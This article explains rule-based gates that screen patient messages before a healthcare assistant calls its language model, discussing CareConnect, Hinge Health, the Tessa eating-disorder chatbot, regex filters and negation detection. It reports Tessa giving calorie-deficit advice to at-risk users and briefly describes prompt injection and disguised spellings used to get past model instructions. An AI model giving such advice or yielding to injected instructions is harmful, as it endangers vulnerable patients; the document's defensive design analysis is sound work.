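# Rule-based gates that decide whether a healthcare assistant may call its language model

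## What a gate in front of the model does

A rule-based gate is code that checks each message to a healthcare assistant before any language model receives it, and decides whether the assistant may call the model. A healthcare assistant is a program that patients write or speak to when booking appointments, asking about a clinic or seeking support between visits. Many such assistants now compose their answers with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. Besides the patient's latest message, the prompt usually contains the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions ("help with scheduling; do not give medical advice").

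A language model writes a new answer each time, which operators can accept for a question about parking. When a patient describes what may be a heart attack, operators may prefer to send a reply that a clinician has already approved, and a gate lets them do so. Each rule in the gate pairs a condition on the message or the session with one of three verdicts. Only *allow* sends the message to the model. Under *block*, the assistant declines the request with a fixed reply that people wrote and approved beforehand, including where to turn instead. Under *escalate*, it directs the user to emergency services, a crisis line or a clinician.

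### One message through the pipeline

A patient might type "I have crushing chest pain, can I see someone Tuesday?" into a clinic's booking assistant. The message describes a possible emergency but is worded as a routine request. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes an appointment assistant called CareConnect, whose design roughly shows how such a message is handled.

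A typical gate first normalises the text, which means putting it into a standard form. It might convert capitals to lower case, collapse repeated spaces and replace curly apostrophes with straight ones, so that "Crushing  CHEST pain" and "crushing chest pain" become the same string. CareConnect also has a voice interface, where speech recognition software turns the patient's words into text before any rule can apply. If the software misheard a word, the gate would apply its rules to the wrong word.

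Next the code tests the text against its rules. CareConnect's rules are patterns in English and Arabic that detect emergencies, requests for medical advice and requests for a diagnosis. A simple pattern, such as "chest" followed closely by "pain", would match the example and return the verdict "escalate". The assistant then sends its emergency directive and stops, without passing the message to the model or looking for a free slot on Tuesday.

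```
message -> normalise -> test the rules -> verdict
    allow     ->  call the model  ->  generated answer
    block     ->  fixed reply: decline, say where to turn
    escalate  ->  emergency services, crisis line or clinician
```

If the patient had asked to see someone on Tuesday about a stiff knee, no emergency pattern would have matched, and the message would have gone on to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that CareConnect uses. The model receives the message, the conversation so far and a description of eight tools, which are functions for tasks such as finding free slots, booking and cancelling. The model proposes a tool call, and the surrounding code validates it, runs it and returns the result to the model. This can repeat for up to ten rounds before the patient gets an answer.

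Hasan and colleagues tested CareConnect on 150 synthetic safety scenarios, and it handled 144 of them correctly (96%). They credit the gate, but they did not test CareConnect without it, so the result does not show how much the gate contributed and how much came from the model and its instructions. They also do not report which six scenarios failed, or whether the patterns or the model failed in them.

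### Five other controls

A gate is a control that acts after the message arrives and before the main model receives any input. Developers call it a "guardrail", but they also use that term for several controls that act at other points. The table lists them all in roughly the order they take effect.

| Control | What it reads | When it acts | Has the main model run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The message and the session state | Before the model call | No |
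| Input judge | The message, often with the conversation | Before the main model answers | Normally not, but the judge is usually a model itself |
| System prompt | Nothing; the model reads it | During the model call | It is running |
| Refusal training | The whole prompt, through the model's own learned behaviour | During the model call | It is running |
| Tool-call gate | The action that the model proposes | Before the action takes effect | Yes |
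| Output filter | The model's answer | Before the user sees the answer | Yes |

An input judge occupies the same place as the gate, but it assesses the message with a language model or a learned classifier instead of written rules. A gate, as the term is used here, always finishes before the main model starts, while the timing of an input judge depends on a setting. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes blocking checks, which finish before the main model starts, from parallel checks, which run alongside it to save time. It recommends blocking checks where starting the main model would be too expensive or risky. With a parallel check, the main model may already have processed the chest-pain message by the time the check flags it.

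A system prompt gives the model instructions but performs no checks. Those instructions influence the model's output alongside everything else in the prompt. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025), a paper about a failed eating-disorder chatbot, lists some ways such instructions fail: disguised spellings like "c@l0r!es", indirect requests, very long conversations and deliberate attempts to make the model break its rules.

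Refusal training also works inside the model, but the model's developer does it, usually long before a clinic adopts the product, and the clinic may have no part in it. Hoag, a health provider, says in its published statement on AI use that it writes system instructions, guardrails and workflow logic for its assistants but does not retrain or modify the underlying models. An operator in that position can add a gate, but can change the refusal training only by choosing a different model.

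A tool-call gate runs later, after the model has read the message and proposed an action. *Autoformalization* means turning written instructions into executable rules, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes a healthcare example. Its rules check the medical orders that a model proposes to file, and one of them forbids marking a service request as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. In *Route Before Response* (2026), a customer service model similarly proposes an action, and code decides what happens to it. The code uses the proposed action and a record of the session's state, so its decision depends partly on how the model understood the request. In the chest-pain example, if the model mistook the message for an ordinary booking, the tool-call gate would be checking an ordinary booking.

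Unlike a gate, the output filter can catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. Rashi Agrawal, who leads AI and machine learning at the digital health company Hinge Health, gave an example in a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026). A healthy 60-year-old man asked an AI assistant how to cut down on salt, and the assistant reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute. After three months he had paranoia and hallucinations, and he spent three weeks in hospital. An emergency rule would not have matched a question about salt, and a gate could have stopped it only if someone had foreseen that such questions were dangerous.

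These controls combine. CareConnect has a gate, a system prompt that limits the model to administrative matters, and code that validates each tool call.

### Hinge Health's stated design

Hinge Health treats musculoskeletal conditions, such as back and joint pain, through software, wearable devices and remote clinicians. In October 2025 it announced an assistant called Robin, whose first task was to recognise flare-ups of pain and summarise them for the patient's physical therapist (Hinge Health, 2025). Agrawal did not mention Robin in her mid-2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference, so her account describes how the company builds such assistants in general and may not apply to Robin specifically.

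Agrawal described a system in which every turn of the conversation passes through code first, and most turns then continue to the model. The code makes the irreversible decisions, such as whether to escalate an emergency or bring in a clinician, and the model cannot overrule them. If a member (the company's word for a patient) mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an acute medical emergency, the code routes that person to 911 or to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. "The model should not even see this turn," she said. She also said that a model with a system prompt is not a guardrail, because a user can override the operator's instructions with a message, an attack known as prompt injection.

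The code layer has two other jobs in this design. It checks identity before anything accesses a member's data, and it keeps clinical questions from reaching the part of the system that handles technical support. Agrawal accepted that a model can help classify messages for this routing, provided that high-stakes cases take a fixed path. The layer may therefore include a learned component, although she described its emergency decisions as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result.

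Agrawal did not explain how the code recognises an emergency. AI Engineer points this out in its write-up, but its own short example program doesn't show how either. The program takes a decision such as "emergency" or "clinician" as input and only ensures that no text generation follows. Agrawal also gave no error rates, so we don't know how many emergencies still reach the model or how many ordinary messages the code diverts. The talk is good evidence of what a company in the field considers sound design, but weak evidence that the design works. In addition to the code layer, Agrawal wanted automated scoring of live conversations and human review of every high-stakes one.

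### The Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to the public from February 2022. University researchers had designed it to deliver Body Positive, a course that draws on cognitive behavioural therapy to prevent eating disorders. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran the software. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would wind down the helpline and move towards automated support through Tessa.

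That May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating-disorder field who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon told her how to diet. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell also said that Tessa recommended skin calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them, CBS News reported. Fortune (2023) reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

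Press accounts differ on what kind of program gave this advice. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reported that Tessa, unlike ChatGPT, "wasn't built using generative AI technologies". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped develop Tessa, told the magazine that the weight-loss advice was not part of her team's program and that she did not know how it got there. Cass did not answer WIRED's questions.

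Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa compose new replies. He said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, similarly reported that the researchers tested Tessa as a closed system with fixed responses and that Cass added generative features to all its products after the launch.

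The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since the researchers built a scripted bot and the company says it later changed the bot. Rauws admitted to the generative component, so its existence is hard to doubt. The admission does not prove that this component generated the replies Maxwell received, and the published evidence for that consists of statements from parties who were blaming each other. Reddy and Reddy still described Tessa as a scripted flow in 2025.

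They also attribute the failure partly to missing input checks. Tessa treated questions about dieting as ordinary questions, although the people asking were likely to be at risk of an eating disorder, and nothing redirected those questions to a safe reply or a human. A gate could have redirected them regardless of which component wrote the answers. Reddy and Reddy went on to test several filters for a bot of this kind.

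Two details complicate the diagnosis. First, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of Tessa's platform that did have an input check. Certain keywords set off a crisis module that asked about suicidal thoughts, but the platform had no rule about dieting. Second, any sensible gate for such a service would allow Maxwell's opening question, which was about how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. The calorie figures appeared in Tessa's answers, where an output filter would have had a better chance of catching them. Reddy and Reddy list the lack of an output filter as a separate fault.

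Tessa's fixed texts had caused problems before, even if the generative feature wrote everything that Maxwell saw. In October 2022, NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" foods and choose "healthy" snacks, which is poor advice for someone prone to restricting what they eat. Rauws told Michigan Public that this wording was pre-scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

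The developers' own study is harder to dispute. Chan and colleagues reviewed conversations with 2,409 users from 2019 and 2020, before the upgrade that Rauws described. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and the program sent its standard praise, "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her too. People had written and approved both replies in advance. The replies were harmless in themselves but became harmful because the program sent them in response to messages their writers had not anticipated.

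Sharp, Torous and West (2023), however, argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. They cite inappropriate replies like these as evidence. But according to Chan and colleagues, that algorithm classified a user's comment as positive, negative or unsure to choose among prewritten replies. The developers list it among their remedies for misplaced praise, so it is unlikely to have caused these replies.

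A gate's fixed replies carry the same risk, and careful wording removes only part of it. After the "Don't eat" exchange, the developers replaced the praise with a neutral line thanking the user for thinking about the question. They acknowledged that the new line still did not address the user's plan to stop eating.

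## How rules recognise what a message asks

A gate can send a suitable reply only if its rules recognise the message, which they do by comparing characters. A rule for chest pain, for example, checks whether "chest" appears close to "pain", without interpreting either word. Anyone can read such a rule and work out what it will match, but patients describe the same symptom in far more ways than the rule's author is likely to think of.

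### From raw text to a match

Before the gate compares a message with its rules, it normalises the text. It makes capitals, spaces and apostrophes consistent, and may also have to replace homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same on most screens, but a rule that spells "pain" with the Latin letter will not match a message that uses the Cyrillic one. Normalisation can also reverse a message's meaning. If the code strips out full stops, "No. Chest pain" becomes "no chest pain".

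The simplest rule is a word list. *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment* (Olorunfemi, Rashid and Khashayar, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses GPT-4o mini to answer questions about cervical cancer. The chatbot's code first checks each message against 19 off-topic terms, such as weather, sports, finance and entertainment. If the message is clearly off topic, the code does not call the model and instead sends a fixed reply that steers the user back to the subject.

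A list like this can easily block a legitimate question. "Can I play sports after a colposcopy?" is about recovering from an examination of the cervix, but it contains a listed word. Off-topic questions that get past the list matter less, because the system prompt also tells the model to decline them. Olorunfemi and colleagues included off-topic requests in their safety tests but did not report the filter's accuracy separately, so we don't know how often it makes either mistake.

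Many rules require more than one word. A rule for chest pain might require "chest" and one of "pain", "tight" or "pressure" within four words of each other. That rule would match "pain in my chest" and "my chest feels really tight", which a search for the exact phrase "chest pain" would miss. It would also wrongly match "I got back pain from lifting a chest" and miss "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me".

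### A weight-loss pattern in plain words

Programmers usually write such conditions as regular expressions, a compact notation that describes many strings at once. Reddy and Reddy printed three examples from the filter that they built in response to the Tessa incident. The shortest is:

```
\b(lose|cut)\s+weight\b
```

The `\b` at each end marks a word boundary, the point where a word starts or stops. The brackets and the upright bar mean "lose" or "cut", and the `\s+` means at least one space, tab or line break. The whole pattern matches the word "lose" or "cut" followed directly by the word "weight". The table applies it to some messages that an eating-disorder service might receive.

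| Message | Match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How can I lose weight fast? | Yes | Correct |
| I need to cut weight before Saturday | Yes | Correct |
| I'm scared I'll lose weight again | Yes | False alarm: the person fears a relapse |
| How do I lose some weight? | No | Miss: another word comes between |
| Tell me the best way of losing weight | No | Miss: the pattern has no "losing" |
| how to loose weight | No | Miss: a common misspelling |
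| What helps someone slim down? | No | Miss: no shared words |

The last message is Reddy and Reddy's own example of an indirect request. A rule's author can fix most of the other misses, but each fix also adds unwanted matches. If the pattern allowed one extra word before "weight", it would catch "lose some weight" but also "Will I lose my weight chart if I change phones?"

Their second pattern looks for "deficit", "restrict", "weigh-in", "skinfold" and "BMI" as whole words. It would stop a message that mentions attention deficit disorder but let through one that says "restricting", which is a different word from "restrict". If the gate normalises messages by converting them to lower case before matching, "BMI" can never match unless the programmer has told the code to ignore case.

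The third pattern matches a number of two to four digits followed by "cal", "kcal" or "calories", but not the singular "calorie". None of the three patterns would therefore catch "Give me a 1200 calorie meal plan", which Reddy and Reddy use elsewhere in the same paper as their example of a harmful request. Their full keyword list is longer and may well cover this case.

### Facts that do not come from the message

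A rule can also test facts about the session, such as the age on the account, whether the user is a patient or a clinician, and whether the user has logged in. If someone asks for "my results" without logging in, the gate can return a fixed reply about signing in. A condition such as "age under 18" doesn't depend on the user's spelling or grammar, so the comparison is reliable. But the fact may be about the wrong person. If a mother asks about her baby from her own account, the rule tests her age instead of the baby's.

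Forms can turn even medical answers into facts of this kind. The cervical cancer chatbot has a separate 30-item risk questionnaire. A typical user sees between 12 and 30 of the items, because some questions depend on earlier answers. Users choose from fixed options in English, Spanish, Yoruba or Swahili. The code converts "Sí", "Ndiyo" and "Bẹ́ẹ̀ni" to the same "yes" and then adds up points, for example 8 for having smoked and 35 for a positive biopsy. A total of 60 or more counts as high risk. Olorunfemi and colleagues checked the conversion for every option in all four languages and found that the same answers gave the same score in each language.

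That is a much stronger guarantee than anyone could give for free text. But it covers only the reading of the answers, since nobody has yet compared the scores with actual screening results. A form also limits people to the answers its author foresaw, and a patient asking about an appointment is unlikely to answer a dozen questions first.

### Negation, time and whose symptom it is

A rule that looks only for the phrase "chest pain" would send someone who writes "I don't have chest pain" to emergency services. Researchers who extract information from medical records faced the same problem, because doctors' notes often list conditions that the patient does not have. *A simple algorithm for identifying negated findings and diseases in discharge summaries* introduced an early solution, NegEx, in 2001. Another program first marks the clinical conditions in a sentence, and NegEx then decides whether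 the sentence denies them.

*Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes NegEx as using regular expressions and three lists of phrases. Phrases on the first list, such as "no signs of", negate a condition that follows them, and phrases on the second, such as "unlikely", negate a condition that comes before them. The third list holds phrases that resemble negations but should not count as such, for example "no change". *Evaluation of negation phrases in narrative clinical reports* describes a version in which a negation word affects conditions up to six words after it. In "I have no fever or chest pain", "chest pain" falls within six words of "no", so NegEx would mark the pain as absent and the emergency rule could ignore it.

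ConText extends this method to determine whether a condition is negated, hypothetical, in the past, or someone else's (Harkema, Dowling and colleagues, 2009, *Context*). As described in *ContextD*, a Dutch adaptation, ConText starts by assuming that each condition is present, recent and the patient's own, and changes an assumption only if the condition falls within the scope of a trigger phrase. The scope normally runs from the trigger to the end of the sentence, or back to the beginning for triggers that follow the condition. Certain words end it early. In "no fever but I have chest pain", the word "but" can end the scope of "no", so the chest pain still counts, whereas a six-word window alone would have negated it too.

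Published tests show fairly good accuracy on doctors' notes. *A simple algorithm for identifying negated findings and diseases in discharge summaries* (2001) reports a test of NegEx on 1,235 findings and diseases in 1,000 sentences. NegEx found 77.8% of the negated conditions, and 84.5% of the conditions it marked as negated were correct. It correctly left 94.5% of the other conditions unmarked. A cruder method found more of the negated conditions (88.3%) but left only 85.3% of the others unmarked.

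For a gate, the 94.5% matters most, because the other 5.5% are conditions that NegEx treated as denied when the notes did not deny them. A gate with the same error rate would suppress its emergency rule for about one in 18 genuine mentions.

ConText did better on negation. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) lists ConText's results: 92% of the conditions it marked as negated really were (precision), and it found 94% of all negated conditions (recall). ConText's developers had worked out the negation rules on 120 similar reports from the same medical centre, which probably helped.

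Chapman and colleagues, who first described ConText, found that it performed well on negated and hypothetical conditions but only moderately on past conditions and those of other people. *SIFR annotator* describes a French version that reached F1 scores of 83.7% to 86.3% for negation, 88.9% and 91.7% for past conditions, and 79.2% to 90.9% for other people's conditions. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 100% is perfect. The range for other people's conditions is weak evidence because one of the two test sets had only six sentences.

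None of these tests used messages from patients. Wu and colleagues attribute NegEx's success partly to the limited number of ways doctors deny a symptom when recording a patient's state of health. A doctor might write "denies chest pain", whereas a patient might write "my chest is fine now". Wu and colleagues also compared four collections of clinical text and found that accuracy fell when nobody had adapted the method to the collection being tested. Chat messages differ from hospital notes far more than most hospital notes differ from each other, so an operator would have to add trigger phrases from real conversations and test the method again. ConText remains popular for clinical notes, and *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* found no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it.

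Medical record analysis also aims to establish what the patient has, while a gate has to detect whether anyone is in danger. ConText would rightly assign the stroke in "my father had a stroke" to someone else. But the father may have had it years ago or ten minutes ago, and "my father is having a stroke" is also about someone else. Similarly, "what if I overdosed?" is grammatically hypothetical, but a person who has already swallowed the tablets might ask it. A cautious operator could therefore let negation and context soften only the rules for minor matters, so people who write "I don't have chest pain" would still get an emergency message.

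### Misspellings, euphemisms and other languages

A user might phrase the same question as "what if I took too many?" A rule that requires a drug name or the word "overdose" will miss this wording. A pattern for "took too many" would catch it, but would also match unrelated questions such as "what if I took too many days off after surgery?"

Misspellings are easier to handle. The rule's author can list common ones, or the code can accept any word one letter away from a listed word. The looser test would recognise "strok" as "stroke", but it would also match "Stoke", so a patient who asked for directions to a clinic in that English city would get an emergency message. Deliberate disguises such as "c@l0r!es" need similar treatment. Reddy and Reddy recommend that operators maintain variants for slang, misspellings and substituted characters.

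Correcting spelling does not help a rule recognise a euphemism. "I don't want to be here any more" may express suicidal thoughts or impatience in a waiting room. Reddy and Reddy list "tone", "shred" and "cut" as covert ways of talking about restrictive diets, and suggest scanning the model's answers for such words. A rule that blocked every incoming message containing "cut" would also block questions about cut fingers.

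Each language needs its own set of rules. "Me duele el pecho", Spanish for "my chest hurts", shares no words with an English chest-pain rule, so it would go straight to the model. CareConnect has patterns in English and Arabic for this reason, but developers must then write and test every new rule twice, and patients may mix languages within a sentence. Rules for negation also have to be redone. The Swedish and French versions of NegEx and ConText needed their own trigger phrases and tests.

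### Danger that builds up over several turns

A series of messages can be alarming even when no single one would alarm an attentive reader. Suppose a woman who looks after her mother writes that refills have become too expensive. In her next message she mentions a drawer full of leftover tablets, and in the third she writes, "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this." A gate that checks each message separately would probably allow all three.

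A similar case appears in *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a test of how models handle conversations with family caregivers. In one scenario of three to five turns, a caregiver who can't afford medication hints at stockpiling pills. Across 17 scenarios, four models detected between 11.8% and 44.8% of the crises. Madad concluded that crisis routing needs to be deterministic.

Madad's results do not support that conclusion for veiled crises. He tested only models, and word patterns are weakest at detecting such crises, so a gate might have detected even fewer. The figures are also uncertain because they come from 68 runs that other models scored, and the models under test date from 2025 or earlier. Madad works for GiveCare, a company in the same field.

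A gate can keep some memory of the conversation. When the second message matches a pattern for spare medication, the code can store that in the session state. When the third matches a pattern for hopelessness, another rule can combine the two and escalate. If the patient named the drug a moment before asking "what if I took too many?", running the patterns over the last few messages together would also help. But each piece must match its own pattern, and someone must have foreseen the combination. Reddy and Reddy count the lack of such memory among Tessa's faults, though their own prototype also lacked it.

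### Six designs on the same prompts

Reddy and Reddy also ran one of the few experiments that compare a keyword filter directly with other controls. They had GPT-4o mini write 100 prompts for an eating-disorder chatbot, specifying in advance which would be unsafe, and removed near-duplicates. Fifty were requests for unsafe dieting content, some made openly and others through euphemisms, numbers or disguised spellings. The other fifty were requests for things such as coping strategies or access to treatment. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, generated all the chatbot's answers.

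The first of the six designs was the bare model with only general instructions. The second gave it a strict system prompt, and the third put a keyword filter in front of it. The fourth used an input judge, and the fifth used an output judge, a model that filters the output. In the sixth, the single-call verdict, the model wrote its answer and a safety verdict in one call, and the code discarded the answer if the verdict was "unsafe" or unreadable. Gemma 2 2B was also the judge in the fourth and fifth designs.

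| Design | Unsafe prompts stopped, of 50 | Time, compared with bare model | Tokens, compared with bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input judge | 47 or 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Output judge | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Single-call verdict | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and operators usually pay by the token. The keyword filter added no measurable delay or token use and stopped more than twice as many unsafe prompts as the strict system prompt, but it still let through 24 of the 50 unsafe prompts. Reddy and Reddy found that the cheaper designs had the largest gaps on indirect, euphemistic and disguised requests, which fits the weaknesses of pattern matching.

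The filter itself may have blocked slightly fewer than 26 of the 50 prompts. The researchers counted a prompt as blocked if any part of the system stopped it, including the model, and the model declined two prompts when tested on its own. The sample is also small. Even if real users wrote like GPT-4o mini, the usual statistical formula would put the true block rate between about 39% and 65%.

Reddy and Reddy report two different results for the input judge. They write in the text that it stopped 47 prompts, but give 50 in their table. They attribute the three misses to harm that lay in the generated answers rather than in the prompts. Since they explain why there were misses, 47 is probably the correct figure. Their explanation also suggests that the output judge did better because it could read the answers.

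The more serious gap is the missing data on false alarms. The researchers planned to record how many of the 50 safe prompts each design flagged, but they published no such figures and acknowledge that the study does not estimate precision on safe prompts. A program that blocked every message would also have stopped all 50 unsafe prompts. The perfect scores therefore do not show that the judges could tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and the keyword filter may compare better or worse once someone counts the safe prompts it stopped.

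### Letting a model read while rules decide

If rules often misread messages, an operator might use a model to interpret them and keep the decision in code. A model can recognise "slim down" as a request about weight loss without a list of synonyms. It can also indicate how uncertain its reading is, whereas a pattern either matches or doesn't. Reddy and Reddy propose a risk score between 0 and 1 with two thresholds. The code blocks a message that scores above the higher threshold, allows one that scores below the lower threshold, and asks for review or clarification in between.

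In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a design of this kind at the University of California San Diego. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 23 April 2026, according to *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* in Becker's Hospital Review. Their chatbot, TriageMD, uses 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family medical guide. Each flowchart leads through yes-or-no questions to advice such as seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department.

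TriageMD first collects the patient's age, sex and main concern. A similarity search uses these to find the ten closest flowchart descriptions, and GPT-4o mini chooses one. The same model then checks whether the patient's reply to each question is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain. TriageMD moves to the next step in the flowchart only after a clear yes or no, and otherwise asks again.

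In tests, TriageMD chose the right flowchart for 84.66% of opening statements on average, ranging from 79.60% to 90.60% depending on which of four models had written them. It handled 99.10% of the replies within a flowchart acceptably. In one error, a 12-year-old girl described a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that made her anxious, and TriageMD chose the flowchart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain. She would then be answering the wrong questions even if every later step were correct.

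The gap between 85% and 99% suggests that reading an open message is harder than following a procedure, but the two figures are less comparable than they look. A model also reads the replies, and once it has reported "yes", following the corresponding arrow is a simple lookup, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in the reading, as it does with a gate. The 99% therefore mostly measures a much easier kind of reading, in which the question is known and the answer can only be yes or no. Liu and colleagues also counted it as acceptable when TriageMD stayed on the same question. With vague replies, TriageMD confidently picked the correct answer in only 23.49% of cases and mostly flagged the reply as uncertain.

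Even small errors add up over a conversation. If a patient answers five questions and each answer has a 99.1% chance of being read correctly, the chance that all five are read correctly is about 96%, assuming errors are independent. But a wrong flowchart may still lead to sound advice, since the flowcharts for wheezing and difficulty breathing overlap. Liu and colleagues tested single synthetic statements and replies, and did not score the final advice that a whole conversation would produce.

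*LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* (Pinto-Mangones, Rivera-Julio and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same division of labour for older people with respiratory infections in rural Colombia. A caregiver describes the symptoms in ordinary language, preferably over WhatsApp. A model enters them into fixed fields, such as breathlessness, confusion and blood oxygen, and a rule engine uses these to assign a risk level. If the oxygen reading is missing and the patient is already vulnerable, the engine raises the risk by one level.

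The researchers built their 60 synthetic test cases directly as field values, so no model had to interpret a caregiver's description. The same rule function produced both the expected and actual results, which could differ only where an oxygen reading was missing. The test can show that the rules handle missing data sensibly, but the study provides no evidence on whether a model would fill in the fields correctly.

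In designs like these, a model reads the message before any rule applies. That makes them closer to an input judge followed by rules, and no longer gates in front of the model. The rules use only what the model reports, which prompt injection might influence. If a patient writes that it feels like an elephant is on his chest and the model records "chest pain: no", the code will apply the correct rule to false information and let the conversation continue.

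The design still keeps one advantage of a gate, because the code can send a clinician-approved reply with no generated text when the rules trigger escalation. An operator can also check messages against plain patterns before they reach the reading model. An explicit statement such as "I want to kill myself" would then trigger the crisis reply without any model, and the reading model would receive only messages that matched no emergency pattern.

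## Allow, block and escalate

When a rule matches, its result determines whether the code calls the model, what the user receives and who must act next. Escalation takes several forms because emergency services, crisis lines and clinicians take over in different ways.

| Verdict | Does the code call the model? | What the user receives | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | A generated answer | Nobody, unless the answer asks for something |
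| Block | No | A fixed reply that declines and names somewhere else to ask | The user, if they still want an answer |
| Escalate: emergency directive | No | An instruction to call the emergency number now | The user or someone nearby, then the emergency service |
| Escalate: crisis line | No | A number to call or text | The user, then a counsellor |
| Escalate: clinician handoff | No | A notice that a person will take over, and when | A particular clinician or team |

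The gate allows a message when it finds no reason to stop it, but the model may still refuse the request because of its system prompt or refusal training.

### A closed request and an open duty

A block and an escalation can use the same few lines of code, which skip the model and send a stored text, but they differ in what happens next. A block closes the request. For example, if a patient asks a booking assistant which antibiotic to take, it can reply that it doesn't advise on medicines and that a pharmacist can help. The patient may never ask a pharmacist, but nobody at the clinic is waiting to hear from them.

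A handoff commits the clinic to respond. If a patient writes that a surgical wound has opened and the assistant replies "A nurse will call you within 15 minutes", the patient may wait by the phone instead of going to hospital. If nobody calls, the handoff is more dangerous than a block, which at least tells patients to look elsewhere. Before writing that reply, the operator has to decide which nurse gets the message, what happens if she doesn't respond, and what the assistant should send overnight.

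An emergency directive leaves the next step to the user. A text assistant usually can't send an ambulance because it doesn't know where the person is, so someone must be able and willing to call. The assistant must also give the right number for the country. Contacting a crisis line takes less effort, since the user can often text instead of speaking, but the user still has to make contact.

Some escalations also need a time limit. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India that separates "go now" from "go today". The distinction matters because many users face long journeys or high costs to reach care. Clinical experts wrote the reply templates for both levels.

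The same symptom can lead to different levels depending on the stage of pregnancy or the time since birth. Under the assistant's policy, a severe headache with changes in vision is a crisis during pregnancy, when it may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. After the birth, it calls for same-day care. The code works out the stage from explicit mentions, such as a week of pregnancy or a newborn's age, and combines it with the symptom. The assistant also has refusal templates, and its restrictions include a ban on speculating about the sex of the fetus.

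Only the first step of this triage is strictly a gate, in which written rules check for explicit danger signs. If they find none, a language encoder compares the message with known descriptions by meaning, so the second step is a kind of input judge. On 150 labelled test messages, the triage found 86.7% of the emergencies. GPT-4 Turbo, which writes the remaining answers, can still direct the user to care if it detects a danger that the triage missed.

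A verdict normally covers one message, so a gate can escalate one message and allow the next. Suppose a patient receives an emergency directive for chest pain and then writes, "It's fine, what about Tuesday?" A gate that checks only the new message would allow it, and the model might offer an appointment. To prevent this, the code can record the escalation in the session state and stop calling the model until the patient answers a fixed safety question or a clinician reopens the conversation.

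### The verdicts in CareConnect

CareConnect, the appointment assistant described earlier, is the clearest published example of these verdicts. Its code uses patterns to check messages for emergencies such as chest pain, difficulty breathing, severe bleeding, loss of consciousness and suspected stroke, and responds to them with an emergency directive. If a patient asks for treatment advice, including which medicine to take or how much, the code sends a standard refusal that refers the patient to a qualified professional. It also refuses to make or confirm a diagnosis.

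Hasan and colleagues mention no crisis line and no handoff to a clinician, so it isn't clear what a patient with suicidal thoughts would receive. An emergency directive would be better than a refusal, but a crisis line might suit many of these patients better than an ambulance.

The allow category includes some medical questions as well as administrative ones. CareConnect lets GPT-4o answer questions about preparing for laboratory tests, including whether to fast, using instructions retrieved from stored documents. "Do I need to fast before my cholesterol test?" has a standard answer, but the answer to "Should I stop my tablets before the test?" depends on the patient and the tablets, so that question belongs under block. A pattern has to distinguish the two questions even though their wording is similar.

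CareConnect passed 144 of 150 safety scenarios, which covered emergencies, treatment advice, diagnosis and the limits of its scope. Hasan and colleagues ran them only with the gate switched on, so some of the passes may be due to GPT-4o's instructions rather than the gate.

The failure analysis doesn't explain the other six. It covers all 56 failures in the full set of 680 scenarios:

| Cause given | Failures |
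|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements, such as a particular doctor on a day with no free slots | 21 |
| Loss of earlier details in long conversations | 18 |
| Ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" | 11 |
| Rare cases, including malformed input and two users competing for a slot | 6 |

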